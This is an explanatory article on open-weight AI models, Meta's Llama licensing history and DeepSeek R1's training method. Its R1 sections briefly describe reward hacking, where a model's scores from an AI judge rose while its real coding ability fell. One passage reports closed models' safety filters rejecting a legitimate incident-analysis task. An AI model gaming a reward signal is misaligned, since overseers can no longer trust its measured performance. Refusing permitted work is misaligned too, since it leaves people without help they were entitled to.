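# Open-weight models and local inference as a counterweight to concentrated AI capability: the evidence from DeepSeek R1 and Llama

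## What concentration of AI capability means and what releasing weights changes

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on computers that its owner controls, and customers use it through an app or a paid interface. In late 2026, the most capable models on public sale, known as the frontier, are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Supporters of open weights see published models as a counterweight because a company has less power over its customers if they can get something nearly as good elsewhere and keep it. Much of the argument concerns Llama, a family of models that Meta began releasing in 2023, and R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

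### Weights, tokens and degrees of openness

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation or an answer. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer sets through training. During training, a computer processes a vast body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes a frontier training run as using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Developers measure text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Each answer costs little, but every token adds to the cost, so sellers quote prices per million tokens. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.

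A model's size determines what kind of machine can run it. The machine has to keep all of the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, in memory. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to produce any one token, and the number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes. A model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones therefore needs as much memory as any other 100-billion-parameter model, but does roughly as much calculation per token as a 10-billion-parameter model.

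Training an AI model is expensive, but copying the trained model costs almost nothing. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the 2024 review of open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, compared AI models with books and television shows for this reason. It put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. Most organisations can't afford to train such a model, so a release they can copy for almost nothing is worth a lot to them.

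Publishing a model's weights lets others run and change it, but doesn't show them how to build another. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts an AI system as open source only if the developer also supplies the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers do this. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the required account of the data. The exceptions are mostly from research groups. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and SmolLM, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that without the data and code, everyone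 who builds on a model inherits the original developer's choices as defaults.

Licences differ too. DeepSeek releases models under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell them. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, requires businesses that sell inference to sign a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many such terms.

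### The layers at which AI can be concentrated

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a brief by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, models, and applications such as chatbots. For judging open weights, it helps to split the model layer into the ability to train a frontier model and the sale of access to one, because releasing weights affects the two very differently.

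| Layer | Signs of concentration | What control of the layer allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia sells over 90% of specialised AI chips (Gambacorta and Shreeti) | Setting chip prices; choosing which buyers to supply first |
| Data centres | Three companies hold 63% of cloud infrastructure (Akimitsu) | Setting the rent for computing power; favouring the owner's own models |
| Training frontier models | A handful of firms | Deciding what new models can do, what they refuse, and whether anyone else gets the weights |
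| Sale of access | Three providers have about 88% of US business use, by one estimate (World Economic Forum) | Setting token prices; cutting off customers; retaining their data |
| Products | ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024 (Gambacorta and Shreeti) | Choosing the model that people meet by default; gathering their conversations |

How concentrated the model layers are depends heavily on whose use one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. With market shares s₁, s₂ and so on written as fractions, the index is

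HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …).

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. US agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculated a score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, or nearly nine equal firms, and 1,410 for cloud computing. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, scored 8,100. The machines that print the finest circuits scored 10,000 because one company, ASML, makes all of them. On these figures, the use of frontier models is the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain, although it is the part that public debate about AI monopolies concerns.

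The chip figures are hard to dispute, but the figure for models is weak. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many competing models. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the market, and its customers have chosen a tool built for switching between models. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that three providers handle about 88% of US enterprises' use of language models through programming interfaces. That estimate appears in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a company that signed a public letter in favour of open weights. If the estimate is right, the index for that market is at least about 2,580, the score if the three providers had equal shares.

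Some companies also operate in several layers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic as the most central firms in its network of supply relations, although its data came from a web search that started with large model providers, which tilts the ranking towards them. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe how strength in one layer helps a company in another: cloud revenue and computing power help it train better models, and the users of those models generate data for the next ones.

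The seller of a closed model has direct power over its customers because it sets the price and can stop selling access. Anthropic commits on its *Model deprecations* page to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, after which requests to that model fail. Access can also end with far less warning. In April 2026, a company with more than 60 accounts complained that Anthropic had shut it out without explanation and offered only an online form for appeals, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. A government that can direct a supplier can also affect all of its customers. In June, Anthropic suspended its flagship models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with US export-control guidance, according to Digital Today's *Anthropic model access block fallout*.

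Customers may not notice a seller's control over how a model behaves until they need something the seller has blocked. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried closed frontier models, but the suppliers' safety filters rejected the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent to an outside supplier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, whose filters also obstruct attackers.

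### A hospital that rents and a hospital that holds a copy

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the immediate consequences of releasing a model's weights. Outsiders can customise the model and run it on hardware they choose, without sending data to the developer. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it.

A hospital that rents a closed model to help write letters about its patients sends each patient's history to the supplier's servers and pays for every token. It also has to trust the supplier's rules on storage. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, pointed out that OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days to check for misuse, even when users had turned off chat history. When the supplier retires the model, the hospital must move to another and test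 its letters again.

In March 2025 the data team at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, opened an in-house service that runs the hospital's own copy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on a single server with one Nvidia H100 chip. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of about 25 tokens, or roughly 19 English words, a second. Of the 322 registered staff, 91 completed a survey, and 44% of those said the service saved them at least half an hour a week. Meta receives no patient data and cannot end the service by retiring the model.

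A hospital that holds a model's weights can also change them. Hou and colleagues, at the university hospital in Erlangen, found that Llama models as released were inadequate for writing their department's letters, so they fine-tuned a small one, training it further on 14,479 physician letters. The letters still contained patients' private details, and the hospital could use them only because they never left its network. Training took about 58 hours on two workstation graphics cards. Five physicians judged the output on ten test cases and rated its practical benefit at 3.4 on a four-point scale. Ten cases is a small sample, and physicians would still have to check every letter.

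Both hospitals still depended on outside companies, since they bought Nvidia hardware and relied on Meta for the original model. They also needed staff who could run the hardware. Quality is another drawback. In Magdeburg, 34 of the 91 respondents criticised the answers, some because the model had invented references. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a radiology study of October 2026, the open-weight models scored below OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3 Chat.

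A hospital without a server can buy hosted inference, which means paying a data-centre company to run an open-weight model. Patient data then leaves the premises, as with a closed model. But several companies can offer the same model, so the hospital can switch hosts if one raises its price or closes the hospital's account.

### Five conditions for a counterweight

One hospital with a working copy is far from enough to restrain the leading AI companies. Published weights can restrain them only if five conditions hold.

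1. The released model must be close enough to the frontier. Customers gain little bargaining power from a free model that cannot do their work. How close is enough depends on the task. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* treats the useful threshold as "good enough" for a job, which an open-weight model can pass while still trailing the leader.

2. Others must be able to afford to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a size that RedMonk considers impractical for local use. The American Civil Liberties Union and its co-signatories told NTIA that open models would produce competition only if someone could host them at the necessary scale.

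3. Users must be able to adapt it. Adaptation takes a licence that permits it, suitable data and people with the skill. The Alliance for Trust in AI, an industry group, doubted in its comment to NTIA whether weights alone tell users enough to make significant changes.

4. More than one supplier must exist, both among the developers who release models and among the companies that host them. Otherwise customers exchange one dependence for another. By mid-2026, according to the World Economic Forum article, most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

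5. Releases must continue. A downloaded copy works indefinitely, but it stays as it was while the frontier moves on. The civil liberties groups warned NTIA that a large developer might withdraw its commitment to openness once it had collected the benefits, knowing that smaller ones could not carry on alone.

The damage a shortfall does depends on the condition. If all releases stopped, the Magdeburg service would still work for some years, because routine letters do not require the newest model. A software company whose rivals use frontier models to write code would be at a disadvantage within months.

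### Commodity, oligopoly and the NTIA review

Some people expect open weights to turn AI into a commodity. They argue that if several companies can copy and host the same model, none can charge much more than the cost of the computing power, and companies selling closed models must then justify a higher price. Nagle and Yue trace the popular form of this view to an internal Google memo that leaked in 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Its author believed that outsiders could quickly imitate new capabilities. Lambert counts Meta among the companies with a commercial interest in making models cheap.

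The opposing view starts from the cost of developing a model in the first place. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that economies of scale push the market for models towards a few firms. They see a risk that one or two firms will come to dominate, and a further risk when the same company owns several layers of the AI supply chain. Both sides can accept that copies of today's models will be cheap, but they disagree about whether anyone outside a small group can keep paying to develop new ones, and about how long a lead lasts before others match it.

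NTIA, which received 332 responses to its February 2024 request for public comment, found effects in both directions. It judged open weights unlikely to change competition much among developers of the most advanced models, because those developers need computing power and other resources that a release does not supply. It compared the $2.6 billion that a US government task force had requested for a public AI research facility over six years with the more than $7 billion that Meta was expected to spend on chips in 2024 alone.

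NTIA expected more benefit further down the chain. A start-up that builds on published weights avoids the cost of developing a model, and no supplier can cut off its access for becoming a rival. Small language communities might get tools that a large company would not find worth offering. But NTIA also saw a risk that many products built on open models would look like competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. Critics who hold that "open" AI does not change who holds power share this concern. NTIA also noted that everyone could come to depend on a single, very popular open model.

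The review appeared six months before R1, and its judgement about the frontier was based on the cost of computing power, not on the measured effect of any release. NTIA acknowledged that it had little evidence. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but also not to rule out restrictions later, and it recommended tracking how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones.

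## The Llama family: a shared base released on Meta's terms

Meta's Llama models are the longest test of whether a counterweight can depend on one company's releases. Meta released four generations of Llama between February 2023 and April 2025, and many developers chose to build on it when they wanted a strong model they could keep. Meta then published no successor for sixteen months. During that gap it launched its next large model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. A version with published weights followed in October 2026.

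| Model | Date | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Approved researchers only; no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Commercial use under Meta's own licence |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Adds a naming duty |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Allows training other models on outputs |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1 to 90 billion | Excludes EU-based developers from the image models |
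| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion total, 17 billion active | Excludes EU-based developers from every model |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not published | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | Open weights |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion total, 42 billion active | Open weights; large hosts need a separate agreement |

### A research release and a leak

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023. In the accompanying paper, Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most shared tests. The smaller model fits on a single data-centre graphics card. Meta published the code for running Llama but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

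About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to some of the sites spreading the model, with little effect. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of the release.

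Businesses could not safely build products on the leaked weights, because the licence still applied. Hobbyists were less cautious, and on 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run Llama on an ordinary laptop. It stored each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, a technique called quantization, so the smallest Llama needed about 4 gigabytes of memory.

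### What Stanford made for under $600

The first Llama models could continue a text but were poor at following instructions. On 13 March 2023, Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning Llama on those examples took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

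Five of the team's students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, and the judges had built one of the two models. Alpaca also stated falsehoods fluently. For example, it named Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania. The team soon took its public demo offline, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. It also barred commercial use, because Meta's licence barred it and OpenAI's terms prohibited using OpenAI's outputs to develop competing models.

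Alpaca's price did not include training the Llama model it was built on. Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 chip-hours, while Meta's paper reports 82,432 chip-hours on the same type of chip for training the underlying model, about 3,400 times as many. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues tested a range of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation examples did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation. Outsiders could cheaply change how Llama answered, but they had to wait for Meta to release a more capable base.

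### Commercial release

Meta's executives disagreed about whether to open Llama 2 to businesses. According to Fortune (2024), supporters thought openness would improve the model faster and at lower cost, and would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Opponents asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers were used to getting free. They also worried about Meta's legal position if someone used the model for hacking. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and most businesses could use it for free.

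The next generations took far more computing power. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 31 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Zuckerberg called the model "the first frontier-level open source AI model", as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Goes to Bat for Open Source AI*. In Meta's own tests, it performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tasks. At sixteen bits per parameter, its weights took up 810 gigabytes, far too much for any home computer of the time.

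### The Llama licence, clause by clause

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta released each version under a licence it wrote itself. The licence lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, subject to several conditions.

Under the best-known condition, a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. Few companies are that big, though Google and ByteDance are, and Snap was when it reported 750 million monthly users in early 2023. A company that passes the threshold later keeps its rights to the versions it could already use. The clause doesn't affect a hospital or a start-up, but it lets Meta decide whether some of its closest competitors can use Llama.

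The Llama 3 license introduced naming rules. Anyone who distributes a product containing the model must display "Built with Meta Llama 3", which Meta shortened to "Built with Llama" in the next version. The name of any model made from Llama must also begin with "Llama". Nvidia followed this rule with Llama-3.1-Nemotron, but DeepSeek did not with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Hardly anyone follows the display rule, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

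The rules on outputs changed the most. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model, so a university could not train another model on them, as Stanford had done with the outputs of text-davinci-003. Llama 3.1 removed the ban, provided that any distributed model trained on Llama's outputs had a name beginning with "Llama". This made the 405-billion-parameter model much more useful. Most people could not afford to run it all day, but they could use it briefly to generate training examples for a smaller model.

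The licence includes an acceptable-use policy that prohibits, among other things, fraud, unlicensed medical or legal practice, weapons development, military use and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta has no technical means of enforcing these rules on a downloaded copy. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Within days, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, so the ban on military use has exceptions that Meta chooses.

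With Llama 3.2, Meta added a policy exclusion that denies people living in the European Union and companies based there any rights to the models that process images as well as text. Meta had complained of unpredictable regulation in Europe. The exclusion does not cover people who only use a finished product, so an American company can sell Germans an application built on a model that German companies have no licence to build on. The exclusion applies to every Llama 4 model because they all process images.

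Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence.

The Open Source Initiative rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source within days of its release. An open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, as the 700-million-user threshold does, or restrict the purposes for which people use the software, as the acceptable-use policy does. Llama also falls short of the organisation's later standard for AI, because Meta describes its training data only in outline. The label also has legal consequences. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk.

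### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Zuckerberg argued for releasing Llama in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the same day as Llama 3.1. He told developers that they could adapt the model, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its terms. He also said that running the largest Llama cost about half as much as using GPT-4o, a figure quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024).

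Zuckerberg wrote frankly in the letter about Meta's own interests. He complained that Apple had for years restricted what Meta could build for its phones, and he did not want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes his wish to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". He expected that if Llama became a standard, as the Linux operating system had, outside developers would produce tools and efficiency improvements that Meta could use. He also argued that releasing any one model would give away little because competitors were so close behind one another.

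He also pointed out that Meta's main business was not selling access to models. Almost all of its revenue comes from advertising, so a free Llama would not undercut its business the way a free GPT-4o would undercut OpenAI's. Columbia Journalism Review added that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud service through which to offer AI cheaply, so it had reason to want other companies to host its model.

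The public-interest argument, as quoted by Time, was that openness would ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Critics in AI safety replied that released models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and that more capable ones could cause worse harm. Zuckerberg thought most of these fears were unfounded, but three months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities made releasing them irresponsible.

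### Llama 4 and the turn to a closed model

The letter predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, fell well short of that. Meta advertised that the larger model, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That ranking belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version came 32nd. Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased variants to raise its scores, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

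Another complaint was that even the smaller Llama 4 model, with 109 billion parameters, was too large for the home graphics cards on which enthusiasts had run earlier versions. Meta had also announced Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion parameters, but never released it.

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July, Zuckerberg published an essay warning that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) contrasted the essay with the previous year's letter.

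The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. The model ran Meta's chatbot, and a few selected partners had access through an API. Kahn noted that this made it less accessible to outsiders than the paid models of Meta's rivals. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said only that it hoped to release the weights of future versions.

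### How the 2024 argument held up

Some of Zuckerberg's reasons for openness supported owning a good model more than publishing one. The clearest example is his fear of depending on a competitor. Once Muse Spark could run Meta's products, Meta had the independence it needed, whether or not anyone else could download the weights.

The claim about revenue was never quite complete. Meta took a share of what some hosting companies earned from Llama, according to a filing in a copyright case against it that was made public in March 2025. By late 2026, Meta was selling access directly. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of the model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. The price is low because customers let Meta train on what they send and receive. A customer who runs a downloaded copy instead gives Meta neither the fee nor the data, so publishing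 weights now has a cost that Zuckerberg had said Meta did not face.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg still said that centralisation worried him more than the specific risks others discuss, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. Yet Meta now withholds its strongest models, as its rivals do. Safety may be part of the reason, since he reserved the right to hold back dangerous models in both his 2024 interview and his 2025 essay. Commercial interest would have led to the same decision. A company that is behind and has no model to sell gains a lot from openness and gives up little, but by 2026 both conditions were less true of Meta. The public record does not show whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

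### The return of open weights in 2026

Meta resumed open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers. Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggested that Meta might have been trying to regain momentum with the announcement after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

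Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open for download. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), lists seven companies that host the model. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which Meta added because a downloaded copy lacks the safeguards of Meta's own services. Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, without deciding whether to publish its weights. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta had also introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, days before the open release and intends to keep it proprietary.

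Muse Spark Open greatly improved the supply of American open-weight models. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, Meta reported a score of 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines Lab. Chinese models were still ahead on coding. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already been available for three months, scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*).

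The new licence keeps much of the old one, including a required label on products and bans on military and critical-infrastructure uses. Its main commercial threshold is based on revenue. Riley reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month, which would exempt companies with up to twelve times as much revenue. Competition among hosts could lower the model's price, but under either figure the larger hosts have to negotiate with Meta, which also sells access to Muse Spark.

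Lambert also notes that the terms cover the model's outputs, leaving it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. He expects many to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. A hobbyist may accept that risk, but a company with lawyers may prefer a model under the MIT licence.

### What lasted and what did not

Meta's turn to closed models did not affect the copies people already had, such as those in the Magdeburg and Erlangen hospitals, and the Llama licence has no expiry date. Other developers had also built on the weights. DeepSeek, for example, used Llama for two of the smaller models it released with R1. Llama's share of new derivatives has since fallen.

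The tools outlasted the Llama releases and now work with models from many developers. Three and a half years after Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run the leaked weights on a laptop, Meta listed it among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. The software company Unsloth has published quantized copies of the model, and its page, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, gives the commands for running them with llama.cpp. Developers who had learned to download, compress and fine-tune models with Llama could apply the same skills to models from China. Some of Meta's licensing practices spread too. Lambert mentions that Moonshot AI has tried a labelling rule for Kimi.

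Llama users did not get Meta's later advances. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Meta had reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. A year later, Muse Spark, Meta's first reasoning model, scored 89.5%. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. Kahn also reports Meta's claim that its new training methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Someone with Maverick's weights could not extract those methods from them, and could not have afforded to train a successor without the methods. Until August 2026, anyone who wanted a newer open-weight model had to find another supplier, and most of the strongest ones were Chinese.

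## DeepSeek R1: open weights, a published method and distilled models

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, eleven weeks before Llama 4. R1 was a reasoning model like o1, which OpenAI had released in preview 130 days before R1. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It had about 150 employees when it released R1, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Unlike Meta's licence for Llama, the licence for R1's weights had almost no conditions, and it allowed developers to train other models on R1's answers. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason.

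### What DeepSeek released

The release consisted of eight models. The two large ones, R1 (the finished product) and R1-Zero (an experimental version), each have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek made both from V3-Base, the model underlying its general-purpose V3, which it had published a month earlier. It made the other six, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on text that its own reasoning model had generated.

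DeepSeek (2025) published the code and models under the MIT licence and told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also changed the terms of its paid service so that customers could train their own models on the outputs. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to train competing models.

The distilled models also carry their base models' licences, which DeepSeek lists on R1's download page. Four are based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as MIT. The 8-billion-parameter model is based on Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model on Llama 3.3, so Meta's conditions apply to them. Nvidia lists both the MIT and Llama 3.1 licences for its packaged version of the 8-billion-parameter model and adds the "Built with Llama" label. A company that wants to avoid Meta's terms has to use one of the Qwen versions or R1 itself.

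R1 is an open-weight model by the stricter standard for open-source AI, although DeepSeek called it "fully open-source". DeepSeek published code for running the model, with an example that uses sixteen H800 chips, but not for training it. According to the OSAI Index, which rates AI models for openness, DeepSeek disclosed a fair amount of detail about the architecture and nothing about the training data.

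DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It posted the first version with the models, and Nature published a longer, peer-reviewed version that September. The first version left out some settings needed to repeat the work. For example, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written soon after the release, Epoch AI had to guess from an earlier DeepSeek paper how many answers the model produced at each training step, and its guess was 128 times too high.

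### Training on problems with checkable answers

A base model such as V3-Base sometimes solves a given maths problem but often gets it wrong. Developers usually began improving such a model by fine-tuning it on worked solutions, many written by people. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step and started with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the score for each attempt determines how its parameters change.

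The scores came from simple rules. The model had to give its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on tests. The model also received a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer with the right markers, but the rules did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model as a judge at this stage because, during long training, a model tends to drift towards answers that a flawed judge overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

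To turn scores into changes in the model, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had developed earlier. The model answers each problem several times, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread. Researchers call the result, Aᵢ, the answer's advantage.

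Suppose the model answers a problem four times and is right once. Leaving aside the reward for format, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer changes the model more when right answers are rare. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

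A large change based on a few answers can damage a model, so GRPO includes two brakes. Training maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

where ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives answer i, divided by the probability that the version which produced the answer gave it. The clip function holds ρᵢ within fixed limits. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, so making a right answer more than eleven times as likely earned no extra credit. Dᵢ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

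The standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer as it began to check results and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

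V3-Base had already processed a great deal of mathematics and code before reinforcement learning began, so it could produce plausible solutions, and the scoring made the correct ones more common. When DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their answers became longer but repetitive, and their results on AIME did not meaningfully improve. DeepSeek published the method, but using it this way required a strong base model and, in DeepSeek's case, 512 data-centre chips.

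### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning V3-Base again, this time on about 800,000 examples. For some 600,000 of them, the model from stage 2 answered problems repeatedly and DeepSeek kept only correct, readable answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
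4. More reinforcement learning, on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests. AI models trained to judge helpfulness and safety scored the general requests.

DeepSeek used those judges for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage 4, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one trial, the helpfulness judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

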